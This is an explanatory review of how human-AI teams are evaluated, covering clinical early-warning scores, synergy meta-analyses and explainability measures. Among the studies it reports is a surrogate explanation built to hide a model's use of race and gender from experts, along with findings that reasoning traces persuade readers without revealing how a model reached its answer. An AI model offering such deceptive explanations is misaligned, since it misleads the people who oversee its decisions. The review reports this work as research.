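# Evaluating the Socio-Technical Risks of Human-AI Teams Beyond Explainability and Bias Metrics

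## Human-AI teams and the usual ways of evaluating them

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces a decision or a product. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside an image classifier and a programmer who hands some of the work to a coding agent. People who evaluate these teams usually concentrate on how often the AI is right and, quite often, on how explainable and fair it is. An explainability measure scores an explanation on how well it reflects a model's workings or how well a user can understand it. A bias measure compares a system's outputs or errors across groups of people. An AI can score well on both while the team performs badly, because the result also depends on what people do with the AI's output and on the workplace around them. Socio-technical risk is the risk of harm from the way technology, people and organisation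 interact.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a nurse on a night shift has ten patients and an AI early-warning score that estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating from heart rate, temperature and breathing. The score is accurate on average, and the hospital has checked that it is equally accurate across patient groups. The screen shows which readings went into it. One patient's speech has become slightly slurred, which can be an early sign of bleeding in the brain, but her heart rate and breathing are normal and her score is low. Hospital policy is to call the emergency team when a score is high. The nurse glances at the low score and moves on to the next patient.

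The explanation on the screen was correct, because normal readings did produce the low score and speech was not an input. The bias measure was correct too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate and the score flags 45 of them. If the score misses one in ten emergencies in every group, the measure shows no difference between groups. Now suppose that nurses who check patients themselves would spot four of the five the score misses. One emergency then goes unnoticed on a ward where nurses keep checking, compared with five on a ward where they rely on a low score instead. The model's accuracy, explanations and bias figures are the same on both wards.

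The gap in the invented score has a real counterpart. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, described a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses heard that it could help catch bleeding strokes early. Beebe objected that those readings change late in such a stroke, after the patient starts slurring words or becomes hard to wake. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot of about a year because its alerts were not clearly better than existing monitoring.

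The closest documented case to the missed emergency involves no AI. HSIB, England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, received a report of a patient whose oxygen saturation fell sharply within half an hour while their NEWS2 score, a points total that hospital staff calculate from vital signs, stayed the same. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus warning signs missed by scoring system used across the NHS*, the investigators worried that such scores gave staff "false reassurance" at a time when many hospitals had moved inexperienced people onto Covid-19 wards. HSIB separately investigated a poor response to another deteriorating patient and found problems with staff availability and confusion over which specialty was responsible for her.

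The opposite failure also happens. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman with very low blood pressure whose record triggered an AI sepsis alert. The sepsis protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse ordered Hart to give them. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter, a sign that the patient's kidneys might not cope with the fluid. A doctor overheard the argument and prescribed a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but if Hart's account is right, the alert became dangerous only when the protocol led to an order for fluids.

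So there are at least four things to evaluate: the person, the AI, the workflow (who sees which patient when, and what a given score triggers) and the organisation, which sets staffing and policies. These are hard to separate. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes how a team of critical-care nurses at Yale New Haven Hospital gets phone alerts based on a patient score called the Rothman Index. The same review notes that the score is only useful if nurses enter their assessments on time. The score is therefore less useful when a ward is too busy to keep its records current, which is also when the nurses most need it.

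### The origin of "socio-technical"

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London began to study the industry in 1949, when output was failing to keep pace with mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Trist (1981) looked back on the work in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had run the whole cycle of getting coal by themselves. The "longwall" method, which used machinery to work a long coal face, needed many more men at once. Managers gave each man a single task and left the coordination to supervisors, whose control became coercive. The project's first paper was Trist and Bamforth (1951), *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*.

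Co-author Ken Bamforth, a former miner, had visited his old colliery and found men on a new seam who had gone back to self-managing groups while working at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped jobs and shifts among themselves, and had few accidents and absences. The researchers later found the same arrangement on longwall faces in Durham, where it was widely thought impossible. Trist reported that groups of 40 to 50 men there produced 25% more coal at lower cost than a comparison face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel. Their rates of accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as high.

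One comparison face is weak evidence, and the researchers already sympathized with self-managing groups. Still, both faces used similar equipment, so testing the equipment could not have predicted the gap. Trist concluded that a workplace consists of a social system and a technical system, and that both economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit. Machinery did not break up every team, however. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray argue that British miners' groups kept their autonomy through several new technologies and payment systems, and lost it only to full automation that included surveillance.

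The word "sociotechnical" has since spread into AI policy and become vaguer. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, complain that officials and companies often leave it undefined, or use it for whatever seems too messy for engineers. They want to keep the older, narrower sense, in which one explains a technology's success or failure by how the machine and the people around it interact.

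### Levels of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three levels, each of which takes in more context. At the capability level, evaluators test the model or its components alone. At the level of human interaction, they study people using the system. At the level of systemic impact, they look at the organisation, the economy or society. Weidinger and colleagues designed the scheme for generative AI but thought it might suit other kinds, and it fits the hospital ward well enough.

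A capability test of the early-warning score would run the model over old patient records and count hits and misses. A test of human interaction would give nurses the same cases with and without the score and record what they did. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes such a test of three AI aids. A systemic test would follow patients through real hospitals, as a study of the early-warning system CONCERN did. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and cut the risk of sepsis by 7.5%, while patients became roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care. Measuring the model's accuracy could not have produced these results, because they also depend on the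 staff who used the system.

Trist had also proposed three levels of study, but his were the work group with its equipment, the whole organisation, and society. Even the smallest of these includes people, so his scheme has no level for the machine by itself, which is where most AI evaluation takes place.

Most bias measures are at that level, where Weidinger and colleagues place both stereotypes in a model's output and worse performance on prompts about particular groups. A typical measure is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind used BBQ on its Gemini models. Fewer studies examine fairness at higher levels, by asking whether a system works equally well for different users or who gains from it across a society.

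Explainability is an odder case because explanations are meant for people, yet most papers don't appear to test them with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The true share is probably higher, because the search included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common term for such tests. An earlier review cited in the paper found tests with users in one in five of 300 conference papers. Even at that rate, most explanation methods would have no evidence that they explained anything to anyone.

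The pattern is similar for generative AI in general. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations considered human-AI interaction and fewer than 10% considered the wider context, according to figures in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The count is three years old, and several leading laboratories have since run experiments with users. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* adds that most safety evaluations test single responses to prompts written by researchers. Evaluators who test longer conversations tend to focus on attackers rather than ordinary users.

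### Why tests of the model dominate

Convenience explains much of the reliance on automated evaluations. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that they are cheap and fast, so developers can run them often and check each small change to a system. Developers can also repeat the same test on a model after every update, whereas a nurse who has seen the cases once remembers them. Studies with people take time and require recruitment and, often, ethical approval.

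These tests are not always cheap. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues note that a single run of HELM, a large suite of tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialist chips, while older benchmarks ran on a laptop within hours. Low cost therefore cannot be the only reason people use them. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said at the same workshop that people usually measure what is easy to measure, not what matters most. For example, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalled in the National Academies proceedings that when advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

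Some people also defend starting with the model on principle, arguing that one fix at the source can reduce risk in every later use, including uses the developer never hears about. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes this view and disputes it. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood control, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levee. A better levee and a more accurate early-warning score are still worth having, but improving one component reduces harm only if the rest of the system allows it, and someone has to check whether it does.

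### Reliance, and three ways of sharing the work

Reliance is whether a person follows, adapts or rejects AI advice. Trust is an attitude, and guidelines quoted in *Trust and Cooperation* describe one element of it as "the willingness of one party to depend on another in a risky situation". People's trust in a system doesn't always match how they respond to it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that colleagues have trouble trusting their hospital's alerts, about half of which he estimates to be false alarms. Hospital policy still requires them to assess every alert, so a questionnaire about trust would reveal little about how those nurses spend a shift.

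Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checks. The nurse with the slurring patient looks like an example, but one missed emergency is not enough to establish the bias. A nurse who has ten patients and a score that is usually right may be using scarce time sensibly by relying on the score. To demonstrate automation bias, a researcher has to show that people check less, or overlook more, when they have the machine's output than when they don't.

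These definitions best fit advice, where the AI offers a score or recommendation and a person decides. AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, have made two other arrangements common. In delegation, a person or an organisation hands over a task and the AI acts. In supervision, a person watches the agent, checks its work and steps in when necessary. Some laws now require this supervision. The University of York expects that clinicians will come to supervise AI as well as use it.

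Delegation and supervision often come together. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure, a job that nurses used to do. The head of the unit told Scientific American that Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse at the hospital testified to the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. Without knowing how many hours the checking takes, one can't tell what the team gained. Reliance is also harder to observe with an agent like Sofiya than with a risk score, because there may be no recommendation to accept or refuse. Evidence of reliance comes instead from which calls nurses choose to review and how closely they review them.

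### Teammate or tool

People who work with these systems disagree about whether an AI is part of the team or something the team uses. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, argues in Scientific American that AI models should function more like well-trained team members, because staff will not use a newcomer that is disruptive or unintelligible. Hart's hospital calls AI one of many tools that support its care teams.

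The objection to calling an AI a "teammate" is that the word implies too much. A colleague can explain a judgement, hear a counter-argument, and answer for the result. Hart could not argue with the sepsis alert, so he argued with the charge nurse, and the staff would have had to answer for any harm to the patient. The word may also encourage people to defer to a system without good reason. But "tool" can make the AI sound more passive than it is. An agent that phones patients changes who does what on a ward, and the sepsis alert became an order even though it was called a tool.

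The dispute is partly about design and partly about blame, and better measurement would not settle either part. It matters less for evaluation, because the combined performance of the nurse and the score can be measured under either description. In Trist's mines, the machinery changed the team even though it was considered equipment and not a member.

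## Whether the team does better than the person or the AI alone

Suppose that a person working alone is right in 80% of cases, an AI in 90%, and the two together in 85%. The team beats the person by five points and trails the AI by five, so its success depends on the baseline, the performance one compares it with. Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone. Synergy is its gain over the person or the AI, whichever does better alone. With T, H and A for the accuracy of the team, the human and the AI:

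augmentation = T − H = 85 − 80 = +5 points

synergy = T − max(H, A) = 85 − 90 = −5 points

This team shows augmentation without synergy. Augmentation is fairly easy to get when the AI is the stronger of the two. A person who tossed a coin in every case to choose between their own answer and the AI's would also average 85%, without judging when to trust the AI.

*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared physicians, with and without AI, to the AI alone on five clinical cases. Physicians scored 28.97 on average without AI and 33.62 with it, while the AI alone scored 33.80. The difference between the team and the AI alone was small enough to be chance. The paper describes the physicians' gain as a "116.1% quality improvement", but their score rose by only 16%.

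Many studies never measure the AI alone. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 67 diagnostic studies compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. The other 31 could test for augmentation, where the team does better than the clinician alone, but not for synergy, where it does better than both the clinician and the AI alone.

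A team can also be compared with a stricter baseline than the better of its two members. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI is wrong in 10, the person in 20, and both in 4. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right in 96. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) measures teams against this ideal and proves that a team that only picks one of the two answers cannot beat it. A team that scored 93% would have synergy of +3 points on the usual definition and −3 on Ferrario's. Although the ideal is harsh as a pass mark, it is useful as a ceiling because it indicates how much a team could still gain by choosing better between the answers it already has.

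### The 2024 meta-analysis

The main evidence on synergy comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Out of 5,126 papers, they kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of the AI's help or scored performance in several ways, so they yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing a team with its baseline.

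The tasks ranged from spotting deepfakes to diagnosing patients, so the researchers needed a common scale. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far scores typically lie from the average), with a correction for small samples. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

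To measure synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with the person or the AI, whichever had the better average in that experiment. The pooled result was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pooled result for augmentation was +0.64. On the imaginary test, teams would score about six points higher than people working alone and about two points lower than the better of the person or the AI.

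The synergy comparison uses the better of two measured scores as its baseline, which slightly overstates the baseline when the scores are close, because chance partly determines which is higher. The augmentation figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy. Results also varied across experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

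The kind of task explained part of the disagreement. Synergy averaged −0.27 when people chose among a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain in creative work was not distinguishable from zero, since it rested on just 34 effect sizes. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *Humans and AI* (2024), made the stronger claim that creative collaborations were often better than either the person or the AI alone.

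Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that teams do better at creative work because it divides naturally. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Synergy in those three averaged +0.22, but the estimate was again too uncertain to rule out zero.

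Who was stronger alone made a larger difference. Synergy averaged +0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. The meta-analysis describes a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that found both positive and negative synergy with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, while the AI was 73% accurate and the team 69%. People alone were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, while the AI was 73% accurate and the team 90%.

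Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong about it. A simpler possibility is that teams do well when the stronger party makes the final decision. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations. The simpler explanation would favour letting the AI make the final decision wherever it is stronger.

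Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. However, a 2026 re-analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests that explanations may help when people also learn the correct answers.

### Generative AI and clinical teams

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and all of it dates from mid-2023 or earlier. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts the figures and reruns the analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Its October 2026 run pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Augmentation was +0.53 and synergy −0.35, so teams using generative AI still did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The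 confidence interval for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one, so the new figure doesn't show that teams have become worse.

The synergy figure again comes from a minority of the research. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and they contributed 171 effect sizes. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the eight outliers among the 54, the loss shrank to −0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, but the researchers' own checks were small in scale. The system also accepts only peer-reviewed work, which causes a delay, so the models in the experiments are probably older than those people use now.

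Teams whose members handled different parts of the task did better on both measures, which fits the hint from the three earlier experiments. But the division itself may not be the cause, because researchers might divide the work mainly on tasks where it is obvious who should do what.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI improved clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieved full synergy. The order of work also seems to matter, since clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first and saw the output afterwards. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, perhaps because they had more to learn from the AI.

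Having the clinician judge first keeps their opinion independent of the AI's, but a language model that sees that opinion may not answer independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which the model answered either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. An image classifier that never sees the clinician's opinion would not have this problem, so the finding from the 52 studies probably needs a different explanation.

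There is still little research on clinicians who work with language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. Together, they gave an estimate that clinicians with AI were 1.59 times as accurate as clinicians without it, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether AI helped or hurt. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a gain of 4.88 percentage points, though Wang and colleagues calculated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Three studies of speed showed no overall difference. The quality of clinical documents improved, but factual error rates were about 26% to 36%. In studies that also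 tested the AI alone, the team did not always do better than the AI.

### If the AI is better alone, why keep the person?

The case for automation is that it would reduce errors. Replacing the team, which is 85% accurate, with the AI, which is 90% accurate, would mean 50 fewer errors over 1,000 cases. Liu and colleagues describe a utilitarian version of this argument, in which automating the tasks that AI does better would reduce harm to patients.

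A 2024 trial gives the argument some support. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of the physicians use a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Models have improved since then. Vaccaro said in the MIT Sloan release that it can be better to leave some tasks "solely for humans, and some tasks solely for AI".

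One reply is that average accuracy is the wrong measure. In comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an anonymous referee of an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis objected that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, severe errors, which an average hides. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 100 errors, 10 of them severe, and the team makes 150, 2 of them severe. If a severe error does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones, the AI's errors do as much harm as 290 ordinary errors, and the team's as much as 188. The less accurate team is the safer choice whenever a severe error does more harm than about seven ordinary ones.

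Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weigh errors by their severity. They also defended augmentation as a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. That seems right, because a hospital that may not use the AI alone can realistically choose only between the team and the unaided clinician. But the referee's argument assumes that people catch the severe errors. That assumption needs testing, since the person who tosses a coin would let half of them through.

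Another reply is that people and AI make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people often knew the right diagnosis when AI failed, and that groups of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable results. Adding one AI to a group of people also helped, as did adding one person to a group of AIs. This is good evidence that people can still contribute, but it doesn't justify the usual arrangement, in which one clinician looks at one AI's advice and decides.

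Critics of automation also raise problems that test scores don't measure. Liu and colleagues mention resistance from clinicians, distrust among healthcare organisations, and unclear liability when an AI errs with no human involved. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) notes that AMIE, a Google system that outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic conversations, cannot practise medicine. It also cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. That result is a reason to be careful when combining good components, but it does not show that a single strong AI needs to work with a clinician.

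A team can also divide cases between the AI and the person. In a talk included in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard accuracy measure, yet its help did not improve their results on average, which Rajpurkar attributed to radiologists giving it too little weight. He proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. Nobody would check the AI on its confident cases under that plan, so its confidence would have to be reliable, and evaluators would measure synergy over the whole workload.

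Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that synergy was never a good goal by itself, for four reasons. Researchers lack a good theory of how synergy comes about. They can calculate it only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whom to believe about a current patient. It is relative, so a poor clinician and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and an overall gain can hide losses for some groups of patients. Finally, it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time and effort the gain required. Counting time and effort also favours some teams without synergy. In one randomised study cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams that screened cancer patients for trials were no more accurate than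 people reviewing charts by hand, but they were much faster.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep synergy as evidence that a human-AI team is reliable. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient diagnosed by a doctor working with an AI wants to know whether that way of working is reliable. A record of synergy helps show that it is, because it suggests that the doctor or the AI alone would have done worse. So do tests at other hospitals, staff training and monitoring after updates. They therefore call synergy "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability, meaning that a team can be reliable without it. They give the example of a perfect AI, which no team could outperform. Synergy would be impossible, yet a doctor who always deferred to the AI would be part of a reliable process.

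The example also shows that the argument is little help in deciding whether the doctor should stay, because a perfect AI would be just as reliable without a doctor there to defer to it. When the team scores 85% and the AI alone scores 90%, those scores are evidence against keeping the person to improve average accuracy. A hospital that wants to keep the person anyway needs a different reason, such as proof that they catch the severe errors or a legal duty to have someone answer for the decision.

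## What explainability measures capture and how explanations change decisions

A clinician overseeing an AI that is more accurate than they are can improve on its decisions only by noticing when it is wrong. Many researchers hoped that explanations would help, because an odd reason would prompt the clinician to look again. Testing this requires observing people as they make decisions, but most explainability measures assess only the explanation.

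### Kinds of explanation

Many explanations highlight the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as words in a review or regions of a scan. LIME, a popular tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), can do this for any classifier. To explain a decision about a text, it removes words, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It then highlights the words with the most weight in the simple model.

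Other explanations use examples. A system might show a radiologist earlier scans that resemble the current one. It might also offer a counterfactual, the smallest change to a case that would have changed the output. A rejected loan applicant could learn that the model would have approved the application if their income had been £3,000 higher.

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Some write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and any of them can write a justification afterwards. Neither text reliably records how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such explanations give reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model produced it.

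### The main measures

Researchers have studied fidelity, or how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, more than any other automatic measure. It is easiest to define for a surrogate, a simple model (such as a short list of if-then rules) that imitates a complicated one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use a definition that comes to this:

fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(S(x), M(x))

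Here M(x) is the model's output for a case x, and S(x) is the surrogate's. The penalty ℓ is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match, so fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the model agree. A surrogate that matches the model on 950 of 1,000 patients has a fidelity of 95%. The formula does not include the correct diagnosis, so if the model misdiagnoses 100 of those patients, a surrogate with perfect fidelity misdiagnoses the same 100.

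LIME needs its surrogate to be accurate only near the case it is explaining. It looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the disagreement between g and the model f, π gives more weight to inputs that resemble the case in question, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty keeps the explanation short enough to read, at some cost in fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead, because a surrogate can match every output of a model while using different information. They built a bail decision model that used race and gender, then a surrogate that left both out and used features such as previous jail time. A surrogate can do this when the permitted features are closely correlated with the forbidden ones. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when shown the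 surrogate than when shown the model's real rules.

Fidelity is also hard to measure when nobody knows the true explanation. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025) describes tests on artificial data, where researchers know which features matter. A method that fails such a test is faulty, but passing doesn't prove it correct. The paper also notes criticism that fidelity scores on real data are unreliable.

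Stability measures whether similar cases get similar explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists it among the automatic measures, which dominate published research. Nobody could use an explanation that changed completely when a patient's temperature rose by a tenth of a degree. But explanations can be perfectly stable even if the model makes the same mistake about every similar patient.

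Researchers can also test simulatability, which is whether someone can use an explanation to predict what the model will do. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates the test by having a language model read an explanation and write five predictions about how the explained model would act in altered situations. This test comes closer to measuring understanding, but a nurse could correctly predict that an early-warning score will stay low for a patient with a normal pulse and temperature without learning that the patient is having a stroke.

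Questionnaires measure user satisfaction. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists typical items, including one on understanding: "I believe that I could provide an explanation similar to the agent's explanation." A person can sincerely agree with this statement and be mistaken. In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people were shown several highlighted images explaining how a model had recognised an animal, and picked the best one. Their choices correlated with the features they themselves considered important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. A high rating may therefore only mean that an explanation fits what people already believe.

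### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give an example of an explanation that can be faithful without helping the user find a mistake. A film review starts by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A classifier labels it positive, and the explanation highlights the praise. Even if the praise did lead to the label, the user sees only text that supports the wrong answer, and the highlights could look the same if the whole review were positive. To find the mistake, the user has to read the rest of the review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

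Suppose the task is to decide whether a maze has a way out. The AI answers yes and draws a path. The user can follow the path, see whether it crosses a wall, and accept or reject it much faster than they could solve the maze. This check works even if the AI didn't find its answer by tracing that path. Fok and Weld therefore argue that explanations improve individual decisions to the extent that they let people check the answer, and that faithfulness matters much less.

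How fully an explanation lets people check an AI's answer depends on the question. In a maze, a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them proves little, and Fok and Weld expect that users would need to see the shortest path to each. Forecasts are even harder to check. An explanation of a risk score can't let people fully check it, because nobody can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend.

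Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. All five results where it did showed synergy. Only three of the other 24 showed synergy, and in those three the teams also achieved it without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, and some of their classifications are debatable.

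### Explanations and acceptance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations improve the decisions people make with help from an AI. Several earlier studies had found that they do, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that blind agreement would gain people little.

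The study recruited more than 1,600 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases. For the LSAT, they were short arguments written by a person. After each item, participants learned whether they were right.

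On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. Teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing the AI's confidence.

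The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, which may have made them more careful.

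People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found explanations useful when a human expert chose the highlights, compared with 38% when software chose them, but the expert's highlights did not make decisions significantly more accurate.

Kim and colleagues found the same effect on acceptance with language models. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers, some with explanations and some without. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

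*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates, who judged a model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly could not check the answers themselves. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, with one kind of explanation or none.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
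|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and people rated it helpful more often than any other text (83% of the time). People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't clearly show this. With full traces, people accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as with two-sided arguments. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

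Readers also miss flaws in the reasoning itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a model's moral verdict on a situation, with written reasoning that often contained an error the researchers had inserted. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% noticed a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed that a crucial step was missing. About 16% reported an error where there was none. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but left their trust in the model about the same, and that trust closely followed whether they agreed with the verdict. Readers probably catch fewer errors in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to look.

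### Explanations that people can use

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result for explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They tested students on LSAT logic questions, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%. Students with explanations accepted more of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 27.5% without explanations. Each group had only 20 students, and no group worked without AI, so the experiment can't strictly establish synergy.

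In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, on visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy. The 27 participants scored 37% alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Only their confidence rose after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can easily compare a written argument with a written question, but find it harder to picture the shapes that sentences describe.

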